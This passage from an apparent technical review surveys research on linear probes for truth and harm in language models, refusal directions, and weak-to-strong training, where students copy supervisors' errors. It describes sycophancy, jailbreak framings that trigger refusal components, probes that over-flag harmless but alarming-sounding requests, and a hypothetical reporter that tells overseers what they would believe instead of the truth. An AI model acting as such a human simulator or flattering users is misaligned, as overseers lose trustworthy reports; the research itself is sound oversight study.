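Refusal may also involve several directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for cones in which every direction controls refusal, as Yu and colleagues later did for truth. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported more dimensions. This may simply be because their activations are wider, with 5,120 numbers at 14 billion parameters and 1,536 at 1.5 billion.

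Wollschläger and colleagues also found that suppressing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test of independence, which two directions pass only if suppressing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed, although each new one tended to control refusal less well than those before it. Suppressing several together had more effect than suppressing one, which suggests they aren't all the same mechanism. But the researchers trained every direction on the same target replies, so their results show several ways to produce a refusal and give little evidence of what each direction represents.

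Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for directions that have a recognizable meaning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and fitted a matrix W that predicts the activations after training from those before it. The difference between W and the identity matrix, W − I, describes what training changed. They split it into perpendicular components with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, and counted how many components k were needed for

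(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_n²)

to reach a chosen share of the total. If training had added a single refusal direction, k would be 1 everywhere. With ordinary supervised training, it was 1 in the first ten layers but peaked around layer 20.

The largest component predicted whether the model would refuse. Some of the smaller ones responded to how a request was framed. In one constructed prompt, a component at layer 14 responded most to "Imagine," "fictional" and "hypothetical," and another responded to the pieces of the name "ChatGPT" in a role-play instruction. This method can detect only what safety training changed, so, as Pan and colleagues note, it would miss any ability to recognize toxic content that the pretrained model already had. Their result is evidence that refusal has several parts, but it doesn't show whether harm does.

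*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 kinds of refusal had different directions. Refusals on safety and content-policy grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. Yet pushing activations along the different directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of refusal features and says that other features, specific to each category, affect the style of the refusal.

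### Different kinds of harm

If violence, fraud and privacy violations each have their own direction, training on labels for only some of them may not teach the others. Zhao and colleagues report that harm directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do.

Maruyama and Pace examined seven categories of harm in OLMo 3 7B, using 1,000 harmful prompts for each. They computed each category's direction by subtracting the average representation of ordinary instructions from the average representation of that category's prompts. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons had similar directions. Privacy was the clearest outlier, and hate speech and discrimination fell in between. They concluded that the categories share a general harm component, but that this component doesn't fully account for them.

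But much of this arrangement existed before the model was trained, when its activations could reflect only the words and format of the prompts. The untrained model's directions also separated harmful from ordinary prompts very well, but the separation fell to near chance when Maruyama and Pace used harmless prompts with the same sentence structure as the harmful ones. So differences between categories may partly reflect vocabulary, and a high score for separating harmful prompts from ordinary instructions is poor evidence that a model represents a concept of harm.

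*Death by a Thousand Directions* seems to show the opposite, that harm is very nearly one direction. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 subcategories of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that in all layers but one, a single component accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the probe vectors. If the probes were equally long and equally similar to one another, any two would have a cosine of about 0.95.

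However, each subcategory had only ten harmful prompts, and the harmless comparison was ten ordinary instructions. Anything that distinguished the harmful prompts as a group from those instructions would appear in all 55 probes and make them look alike. This may have happened, because the weapons probe at one layer and the data-theft probe at another shared nine of the ten words that triggered them most strongly, including "Talal," "Halifax," "Fairfield" and "the." Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were accurate too, so the original direction did not hold all the information about the category.

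A study of model weights gives stronger evidence that different kinds of harm have something in common. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) located weights that mattered for producing harmful responses but not for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. This changed about 0.0005 to 0.001% of a model's weights and greatly reduced its harmful output, even when its refusals were bypassed. Zeroing weights located with malware examples alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Orgad and colleagues excluded training prompts that also belonged to the test category, so shared examples alone don't explain the overlap.

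Their altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks, so a model uses partly different weights to produce a harmful response than to judge a request. They found a shared mechanism for producing harm, whereas a classifier trained on weak labels needs a shared way of judging it.

### Testing probes on unfamiliar harm

Probes can miss most harmful requests from a new source. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes on two Gemma 3 models were 98.8 to 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets used to train them. The same probes caught only 0 to 34% of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests. Tsatsos notes that classifiers using only word counts did about as well as these probes.

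Tsatsos's own test came closer to measuring transfer between categories. It used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, such as questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven of the eight prompt groups and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each group in turn. Across four base models, the probes' average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text, so the probes had clearly learned something beyond vocabulary.

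Only two of the groups, discrimination and privacy, correspond to a kind of harm. The other six are based on why a safe prompt sounds dangerous, such as a figure of speech or a question about a historical event. Each probe was also trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth. A developer who had labels only for violence would need a probe to generalize much further.

On OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, the same probes reached an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.84, and the text-only classifier reached 0.64. They flagged 29 to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They had therefore partly learned to detect how alarming a request sounds.

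These results also help explain why the figures in *False Sense of Security* are so low. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but the same threshold caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. The probes still ranked toxic prompts above benign ones more often than not, as measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A detection rate near zero on new data can therefore mean that all the scores have shifted while some of the ranking is intact. If so, using a few correctly labeled examples to move the threshold could fix much of the problem.

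### Labels that cover only some harms

A small example shows when partial labels would be enough. Suppose there are k kinds of harm, and an answer is harmful if it belongs to any of them. Measured from the average harmless answer, the average activation for category j is

d_j = √ρ c + √(1 − ρ) u_j

where c is a component that all the categories share and u_j is specific to category j. All of these components are perpendicular and have length 1, so the cosine between any two categories is ρ.

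The labels cover m categories equally. A difference-of-means probe learns the average of their directions, θ = (d₁ + … + d_m)/m. Its average scores are then:

- 0 for harmless answers
- ρ + (1 − ρ)/m for categories the labels cover
- ρ for categories they don't cover

If the threshold is halfway between the two averages seen in training, the probe will usually catch a missing category only when ρ is greater than 1/(m + 1).

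If the harms are violence, fraud and privacy violations, and the labels cover only violence and fraud, the cutoff for ρ is one third. With ρ = 0.2, violence and fraud score 0.6 on average and the threshold is 0.3. Privacy violations score 0.2, so the student misses most of them. With ρ = 0.4, privacy violations score 0.4 against a threshold of 0.35, so the student catches most of them without having been trained on any.

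Wrong labels do more damage than missing ones. If ρ stays at 0.4 but the supervisor labels privacy violations as harmless, so that they make up 10% of the "harmless" training answers, the probe now subtracts a little of the privacy direction. Privacy violations then score 0.30 on average, below the threshold of 0.345, so the student misses most of them again.

An average score could hide this. Suppose that, of 1,000 test answers, 600 are harmless, 300 are violent or fraudulent, and 100 violate privacy. A student that gets everything right except the privacy violations is 90% accurate overall and 0% accurate on privacy. It would score 100% against more labels from the same supervisor, because those labels contain the same errors.

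Full training changes the activations as well as the probe, so the exact cutoff wouldn't apply to a real student. The value of ρ is also uncertain. Shah and colleagues' results imply about 0.95, which would make partial labels more than sufficient, but comparing every category with ordinary instructions probably inflates that figure. That comparison also affects what the shared component c represents. If c mostly represents "sounds alarming," a student trained on violence and fraud might catch privacy violations by learning that concept instead of harm. It would then also flag a parent who, to protect a child, asks how stalkers find people's addresses.

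## How separability changes with model size and training

Supporters of the elicitation argument want it to hold for models more capable than any probed so far. Their case would be stronger if truth and harm became easier to separate as models grow or train for longer. Developers usually increase size and training together, so either could explain why a newer model does better. A larger model can also get a better probe score for a reason unrelated to truth or harm.

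### Separating meaningless labels

Suppose a researcher labels 4,000 statements by flipping a coin, then trains a probe on activations with 4,096 dimensions. The probe can get every training label right. This follows from a result that Thomas Cover published in 1965, which counts the ways a flat boundary through the origin can split n points in d dimensions:

C(n, d) = 2 × [sum of (n − 1 choose k) for k from 0 to d − 1]

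If n points in d dimensions are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent, a linear probe can fit C(n, d) of their 2ⁿ possible labelings. When n is at most d, C(n, d) equals 2ⁿ, so the probe can fit every labeling. It can fit exactly half of the labelings when n = 2d, and almost none when n is much larger than 2d.

Larger models have wider activations, which make it easier for a linear probe to fit even random labels, and this distorts comparisons between models. If 4,000 examples are labelled by coin flip, a probe on the 1,536-dimensional activations of Qwen2.5 1.5B would almost certainly make some training errors, while a probe on the 5,120-dimensional activations of the 14B model need not make any. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) derives a related bound, showing that a linear probe's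 ability to fit random labels grows at most in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples.

Testing on new examples removes most of the problem, since a probe can't predict labels assigned at random to each example. But a probe can still do well on new examples for the wrong reason. One way to check is to compare its score with its score on control labels, which the researcher creates by giving each city a random label and applying it to every statement about that city. A probe that predicts these labels well on new statements is only recognizing cities, so the researcher should measure how much better it does on the real labels.

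Another control is an untrained model of the same width. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. On held-out statements, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the width of the activations can't explain the trained model's score. Harm probes don't always pass this test. Maruyama and Pace found that even an untrained model's activations separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions.

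### Larger models

The idea that larger models represent truth more linearly goes back to Marks and Tegmark, who compared three sizes of LLaMA-2 in 2023. They plotted activations for statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y." In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty." In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along the same direction for both kinds. Probes also transferred better between topics in the larger models.

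Across the layers of the 13B model, the directions for city statements and their negations similarly went from opposite to perpendicular to aligned. A small model might therefore seem to lack a general truth direction because the researcher looked at too early a layer.

Bao and colleagues tested more models. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes generalized on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. But they generalized on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B, which is barely larger than Llama-2-7B. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on several times as much text as Llama 2, so training may have mattered as much as size, although the two generations differ in other ways.

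Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient criterion. They also used only one layer from each model, so the choice of layer could account for some of the failures.

Some of the earlier evidence on harm comes from fine-tuned models. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained preference models (also called reward models) with 6.4 to 175 billion parameters. A 175B model supplied the training labels by judging which of two responses was better for humanity. Even the smaller preference models learned to detect harmlessness "rather well," but performance on subtler traits, such as a stated desire to keep one's options open, jumped between 52 and 175 billion parameters.

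The harmlessness test used 500 comparisons on which four crowdworkers had agreed, so it probably contained mostly clear cases. The jump may also be less sudden than it looks, because a comparison counts as correct only when the preference model scores the harmless answer above the risky one. The gap between the scores can narrow steadily without changing the result until they cross. These results suggest that a model with a few billion parameters can learn to recognize overt harm, but they don't show that the pretrained models already encoded harm linearly, because fine-tuning can teach a model new distinctions.

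Wu and Wei (2026) made the most thorough comparison of model sizes in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They found that many public safety datasets were unsuitable, because probes did almost perfectly after 32 labels or the labels ran out before performance leveled off. A classifier given only the words could often predict the labels too. Wu and Wei therefore built datasets from minimal pairs, which differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, one pair matches a request about printing passable twenty-pound notes at home with one about printing stage money.

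They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with up to a million labels for each of six tasks, including truth and general harm. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so lower is better. For truth in Qwen2.5, the error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, and approximately followed

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size of a Qwen2.5 model thus cut the error by about 14%. The cut was 24% in Qwen3.5 but only 7% in Ministral-3, so the benefit of size depends heavily on the family. The truth figures come from a probe that reads every layer and token, but a simple linear probe on the last token followed the same kind of curve. Error fell with size on every task in every family, including general harm.

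These results are hard to attribute to wider activations. At 7 billion parameters, the last-token probe had 3,584 weights and up to a million training examples, far more than it could fit by chance according to Cover's result. The researchers also tested it on 36,000 other examples.

Larger models might do better only because they know more facts. For example, a 0.5B model may never have learned that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, which is one of the true statements. In that case, the fall in error would reflect knowledge and be little evidence of how the model encodes truth. The sycophancy task offers a partial check. In each example, the assistant agrees with a user's claim, and the probe has to detect whether the claim is false. Wu and Wei used only facts that a 0.5B model had judged correctly, and error still fell with size. The small model probably judged some of these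 correctly by luck, but the result suggests that more knowledge is not the whole explanation.

Larger models also needed fewer labels. With D labels, the error in Qwen2.5 was roughly

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

As labels are added, the error falls from chance, 0.5, toward the model's minimum, E(N). In fits to individual models, the 0.5B model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway to its minimum, and the 72B model needed only 240. This is consistent with labels mostly identifying something a large model already represents. But all the truth labels were correct by construction, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred unreliable labels would work as well.

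### Longer training

To study training time separately, researchers can save copies of a single model as it trains, called checkpoints, and probe each one. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, did this after working out how a truth direction could form in a much simpler model. Their toy model reads a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British." In some sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A truth direction then develops as follows:

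1. **Memorization.** The model learns which attribute usually goes with each subject.
2. **Incentive.** If the first attribute is wrong, the second is probably wrong too, so keeping track of whether the first was right improves the next prediction. When a share ρ of the sequences is true and there are very many attributes, the average saving in prediction loss approaches −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).
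3. **Comparison.** The model adds together a signal from the subject, which includes the attribute it expects, and a signal from the attribute it actually read, with the opposite sign. If they match, they largely cancel, leaving a shorter activation vector for true statements than for false ones.
4. **Normalization.** The model rescales all activations to the same length, a standard operation called layer normalization. This stretches the shorter vectors more, so components that were equal in true and false statements become larger in the true ones, and a linear probe can use the difference.

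The stretching also makes the model more confident in the attribute it has memorized for the second subject, which is how tracking truth helps it. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalization, no linear probe could separate true from false at the first attribute in this model. In a trainable version where 99% of the sequences were true, memorization took under 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly decodable only after about 7,500.

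The incentive depends on false statements appearing near other false statements in real text. As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues cite news articles in which events annotated as "certainly false" occurred together about twice as often as expected by chance. But these annotations mark events that an article presents as not having happened, so an accurate article can contain them. A test on Llama3-8B is more convincing. The model was about 4.6 times less likely to complete a statement correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones.

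In Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on ordinary text, memorization and the performance of truth probes improved together. The probes classified the statements before the final one as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

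Before any training, the model scored 0.383 when it should have scored about 0.5, so small differences between checkpoints probably mean little. The overall rise is much larger, and training must have produced it because the model's size never changed. There was no clear break between memorizing facts and encoding truth, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalization created the truth signal in Pythia. Their mechanism is one way a truth direction could form, but large models may form theirs differently.

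Harm-related concepts may become separable early. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed 360 checkpoints of a 7B model for truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, stereotypes and typos. Held-out accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. But they split public datasets at random, and if some labels were easy to predict from the words, accuracy could level off long before the model stopped improving at harder distinctions. Wu and Wei report that error on their own harder datasets keeps falling as pretraining continues.

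The direction for truthfulness seems to have been fairly stable by halfway through training. Qian and colleagues took a difference-of-means vector from the midpoint checkpoint and added it to the activations of the finished chat model. This raised the chat model's score for truthful and informative answers from 0.37 to 0.68, about as much as a vector taken from the chat model itself did.

Training data also affects separability. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7B models on 600 billion tokens each and varied when they introduced safety data, such as refusals and harmful passages rewritten with warnings. Introducing it earlier made safe and harmful text easier to separate linearly, especially when the data included tags marking unsafe passages. Models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total,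 so timing may not be the cause. Learning to predict the tags also amounts to training on harm labels, so the developers partly taught the model any harm direction produced this way.

Post-training seems to preserve the concepts of truth and harm. Wu and Wei found lower truth error in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 than in the base version at every size. Tsatsos found that harm probes trained on base models worked about as well on their chat and distilled successors, even though the harm direction had rotated by as much as 35 degrees.

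### Rival concepts

As models grow and train, concepts other than the ones a developer wants also become easier to separate. Teo and colleagues trained probes to tell descriptions of happy events from unhappy ones and tested them on emotions that were not in the training data. The probes were clearly more accurate in models with more than about 2,000 activation dimensions, though those models also had more parameters, so width may not be the reason. Emotional tone is close to sentiment, which a probe is likely to confuse with harm. In Qian and colleagues' checkpoints, the presence of typos also became easier to detect early in training.

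Ravfogel's mechanism could strengthen a direction that competes with the truth direction. In the toy model, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject, so where popular misconceptions outnumber corrections in the training text, the same process would produce a direction for what people commonly write.

The concept a model learns from weak labels depends on how clearly it represents each candidate compared with the others. Suppose that between a small model and a large one, probe error falls from 0.10 to 0.05 for harm and from 0.10 to 0.02 for "sounds alarming." The large model represents both concepts more clearly than the small one, but it represents "sounds alarming" more clearly than harm. If both concepts fit the weak labels equally well, training could be more likely to settle on "sounds alarming" instead of harm in the large model.

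## How wrong labels can select the right concept

Whether a student learns harm or "sounds alarming" depends on how strongly its activations represent each concept and how well each concept predicts the weak labels. These two factors can favor different concepts. A model with only two concepts can be solved exactly.

### Two concepts and one set of labels

Suppose a model's activation for each statement has two numbers, (a·t, b·r). The truth value t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Tone is the rival concept, and its value r is +1 if the statement sounds confident and −1 if it doesn't. Half the statements are true, half sound confident, and the two properties are independent. The constants a and b set how strongly the model represents truth and tone. The supervisor sometimes mistakes confidence for truth, so its labels match t with probability p and r with probability q.

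A difference-of-means probe trained on these labels learns the direction

θ = 2 × (a(2p − 1), b(2q − 1))

Leaving out the factor of 2, its score for a new statement is

a²(2p − 1)·t + b²(2q − 1)·r

and it classifies the statement as true if the score is positive. When truth and tone agree, relying on tone does no damage. When they conflict, the probe follows truth only if

a²(2p − 1) > b²(2q − 1)

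The strengths are squared because a more strongly represented concept both separates the two averages more and moves the score more. Logistic regression starting from zero weights also takes its first step in this direction, because it initially gives every statement a probability of one half.

Let p = 0.75, q = 0.65 and a = 1. If b = 1, the comparison is 0.5 against 0.3, and the student classifies every statement correctly even though a quarter of its labels were wrong, so its PGR is 1. If the labels are equally good but the rival is stronger, with b = 1.5, the comparison is 0.5 against 0.675. The student then follows tone and is right only half the time, which is worse than its teacher and gives a PGR of −1.

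Longer training removes this dependence on strength. Given p and q, the labels match t for 90% of the statements where truth and tone agree, and for 60% of those where they conflict. A fully fitted logistic regression reproduces both rates exactly. In that fit, truth changes the log-odds by 1.30 and tone by 0.90, whatever a and b are, so the regression follows truth whenever the two conflict. With b = 1.5 and a step size of 0.1, the student follows tone for about the first 24 steps and truth after that.

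The relative strength of concepts' representations therefore matters when training stops early or regularization keeps the weights small. A penalty on large weights favors strongly represented concepts, because a weakly represented one needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the score. Developers who stop training early to avoid copying the supervisor's errors also favor competing concepts that are strongly represented.

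### Random errors and patterned errors

If the supervisor's mistakes are random, tone matches half the labels, so q = 0.5 and the rival's term in the score is zero. With enough labels, the student is then always right for any p above 0.5, however strong the rival is.

With a limited number of labels, every irrelevant concept correlates slightly with them by chance, so the probe gives it a small weight. If there are 4,000 irrelevant directions, each as strong as truth, a difference-of-means probe trained on 4,000 labels that are 75% accurate would be about 69% accurate. With 64,000 labels, it would be about 98% accurate. More data reduces the effect of random label errors, and the amount needed grows with the number of irrelevant directions.

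In their experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues also combined random errors with patterned ones. The supervisor was a probe on the first 300 numbers of the student's own activations, so the student could reproduce it exactly. They then flipped some of the supervisor's labels at random. The student removed the random errors but kept the patterned ones, so its accuracy roughly matched the supervisor's accuracy before the flips and rose no higher.

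They also made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of mistake. In one set, they flipped the labels of the longest examples. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students learned the length-based errors much faster than the errors of a real weak model, while students trained on random errors often kept improving throughout training.

The theory by Somerstep and colleagues makes a similar distinction. A supervisor in their framework is either noisy, with errors that average to zero, or biased, with the wrong underlying function. Training on noisy labels wastes data but leads to the right answer eventually. For biased labels they study regularization of strength η that pulls the student back toward its pretrained state, and they prove that its expected squared error is at least

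[1/(1 + η)]² × (supervisor's squared bias) + [η/(1 + η)]² × (pretrained model's squared bias)

plus a further term that is never negative. With η = 0 the student inherits the supervisor's whole bias. With η = 1 it keeps at least a quarter of each. Regularization toward the pretrained model therefore helps only to the extent that the pretrained model was already close to the desired behavior.

A student can also fail to learn a patterned error because it can't represent the error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that fit labels by linear regression on fixed activations. They split the supervisor's error into a part that some linear function of the activations can reproduce and a part that none can. With enough data, the student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. Label accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether the student will improve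 on the labels. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

This complicates the elicitation argument, which relies on the strong model having rich representations. Those representations may include the concepts that explain the supervisor's mistakes, in which case the student can learn the mistakes too. The result assumes frozen activations and a learner whose output is linear in the labels, so it doesn't cover full fine-tuning.

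Sometimes the pattern in a supervisor's errors comes from its data instead of its limited ability. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives the example of photographs that usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts. A teacher trained on these photographs mixes up animal and background. In the paper's regression model, a student with enough weak labels still beats the teacher if unusual backgrounds are as common in the student's data as in the teacher's. If the proportions differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student can fail even with unlimited weak labels. A safety supervisor would face this kind of mismatch if it were trained on ordinary conversations and then labeled deliberate attacks.

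The supervisor may also lack part of the target concept. In the linear-regression theory of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student filters out some of the supervisor's noise, but gaps in what the supervisor can represent limit the student, which discards information it could have learned. A supervisor with no notion of privacy could limit a student in this way even if the student already represents privacy well.

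### The supervisor's own judgment as a rival

Tone matches only 65% of the labels in the example, so training eventually selects truth over tone. The greatest risk is that it instead selects the supervisor's own judgment, which matches every label.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrated this problem with a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show. The developers add a reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on answers from people who watch the video. The reporter could learn to translate what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer, or it could learn to give the answer a person watching the video would give. ARC calls the first a direct translator and the second a human simulator. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator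 reports the theft, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is still there.

If the people labeling the training data make no mistakes, the two reporters give identical answers in training and fit the labels equally well. Any mistake favors the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. ARC's report mostly sets mistakes aside because the problem is hard enough without them, but weak labels contain many.

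The two-concept example can include this rival if s, the supervisor's judgment, replaces tone, and c is the strength with which the student represents s. The labels equal s, which matches the truth 75% of the time. At the first step of training, the student follows truth when truth and s conflict only if a²(2p − 1) > c². With a = 1, c must be below about 0.71. Because s always matches the labels, its weight keeps growing as training continues, until the student copies the supervisor.

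| Rival | Strength | Labels it matches | Student's accuracy after the first step | Accuracy when fully fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, unrelated to the errors | any | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Tone, which misleads the supervisor | 1 | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Tone, which misleads the supervisor | 1.5 | 65% | 50% | 100% |
| Supervisor's judgment | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Supervisor's judgment | 1 | 100% | 75% | 75% |

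With c = 0.5, the student is right about everything at first and starts copying after 80 to 90 steps of size 0.1. Early stopping helps here, but it hurts when tone is the rival and b = 1.5. A developer who doesn't know which rival is the stronger threat can't tell whether to train longer or stop sooner.

If the supervisor makes no mistakes on the training examples, its judgment always matches the truth, so the labels can't distinguish the two. Truth and the supervisor's judgment then influence the score in the ratio a² to c² throughout training. On a later case that would fool the supervisor, the student follows whichever concept it represents more strongly. More training on the same kind of example would not change this.

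The students in Burns and colleagues' main experiments did copy their supervisors' errors. A student that was always right would agree with a 75% accurate supervisor 75% of the time, so any higher agreement must include shared mistakes. Without special measures, agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during training. On the ChatGPT preference data, the decline began before the student had seen every example once. Stopping at peak accuracy, which can only be identified with correct labels, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference data. On the language benchmarks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with choosing when to stop using the weak labels.

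The example suggests that larger students may have copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to fit them, because c was small. GPT-4's pretraining did not require it to predict the mistakes of a particular small model, and Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting one another's errors from limited data. With human supervisors, c would probably be larger, and larger models might then copy more errors.

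Some human errors are also simple enough to learn quickly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first. That would explain why students ignore many scattered mistakes but learn sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Sycophancy is a simple rule that accounts for a large share of the flawed feedback. As a remedy, the paper proposes describing the evaluator's bias in every training prompt, then describing an unbiased evaluator when the model is in use.

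The method was tested on a model that had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing varied from 0.5 to 1.5, while the reward for correctly disagreeing was always 1. The trained model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers without descriptions and 21.6% with them, although it kept its original sycophancy in three of the nine training runs. The test was fairly lenient because honest answers already received a higher reward whenever the reward for wrongly agreeing was below 1, and the descriptions identified those cases. To use the method on real feedback, developers would have to know what the bias is and when it is strongest.

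The weak labels alone are not enough to tell whether the student has picked the wrong concept. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are all identical, but the truth differs. A student trained on one supervisor's labels is better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Correct labels would settle the question, and a few may be enough. In the two-concept example, a few correctly labeled statements on which truth and tone conflict would show which of the two the student follows.

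### Rewarding the student's own confidence

Burns and colleagues tried to discourage copying by changing the training objective. Their auxiliary confidence loss is

L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to example x is "yes," and f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a mismatch between a prediction and its target. The term f̂(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1, with the cutoff chosen so that half of each batch becomes 1. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

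This is equivalent to training on a blended target, (1 − α)f_w(x) + αf̂(x), where f_w(x) is the supervisor's label and f̂(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the student gives an answer a 30% chance of being harmful, while the supervisor gives it 90%. With a cutoff of one half, the student's prediction rounds to 0, so with α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.23. Because this is below 30%, training makes the student slightly more confident that the answer is harmless, despite the supervisor's strongly opposing label.

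The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It worked mainly by reducing the student's agreement with the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

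The confidence loss strengthens whichever concept the student is already following, though. In the two-concept example with b = 1.5, ordinary training switches the student from tone to truth after about 24 steps. If α is already above one sixth by then, the student never switches. When the two concepts conflict, the labels give truth a probability of only 0.6, and multiplying this by 1 − α brings the target below one half. The student would remain at 50% accuracy and grow more confident. The confidence loss therefore works only if the student is following the right concept by the time α becomes large.

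The confidence loss does little to stop the student from copying its supervisor's errors when copying is easy. When every prompt revealed the weak label, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) with this loss was 0.046, compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks. In the ordinary setting, where prompts didn't reveal the label, Burns and colleagues also tried generic regularization, including stronger weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and low-rank updates, without significant gains. They note that such methods might matter more where the student can easily imitate its supervisor.

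A related approach is to choose training examples by confidence, and it seems to matter whether that confidence is the supervisor's or the student's. Burns and colleagues kept only the examples on which the supervisor was most confident, which helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but not when they were 70 to 80% accurate. Liu and colleagues trained the student on all the weak labels, then retrained it on the examples on which the student itself was most confident. This improved results on several image benchmarks with misleading backgrounds. Like the confidence loss, retraining this way should work only if the student is already more reliable than its supervisor on the examples where the student is confident.

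### Pretraining as a warm start

In the two-concept example, pretraining has already isolated truth as one of two directions. Two theories from May 2026 cover the case where pretraining has only partly isolated truth.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, represent each input as a vector x of d random numbers. The inputs vary equally in every direction except one, v, which stands for the main concept that pretraining extracts. Three quantities describe the situation:

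- The signal strength λ is the extra variance along v. The variance is 1 + λ in that direction and 1 in all others.
- The alignment ρ is |v·v*|, where v* is the direction of the concept the developer wants. It is 1 if pretraining found exactly that concept and 0 if it found something unrelated.
- The supervisor bias φ is an upper limit on how far the average training gradient from weak labels can differ from the one from correct labels. Errors that average out don't contribute to it.

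The correct label for x is f(v*·x), where f is a nonlinear function chosen to make the concept hard to learn. The first and second derivatives of f average to zero, so the labels contain no linear or quadratic trend that would lead training toward v*. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, a student that starts in a random direction makes essentially no progress, even on correct labels.

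Principal component analysis represents pretraining. It finds the direction along which unlabeled inputs vary most, but doesn't determine which end of that direction is positive. The student starts from whichever end fits the weak labels better, so at this stage the labels supply only one bit of information.

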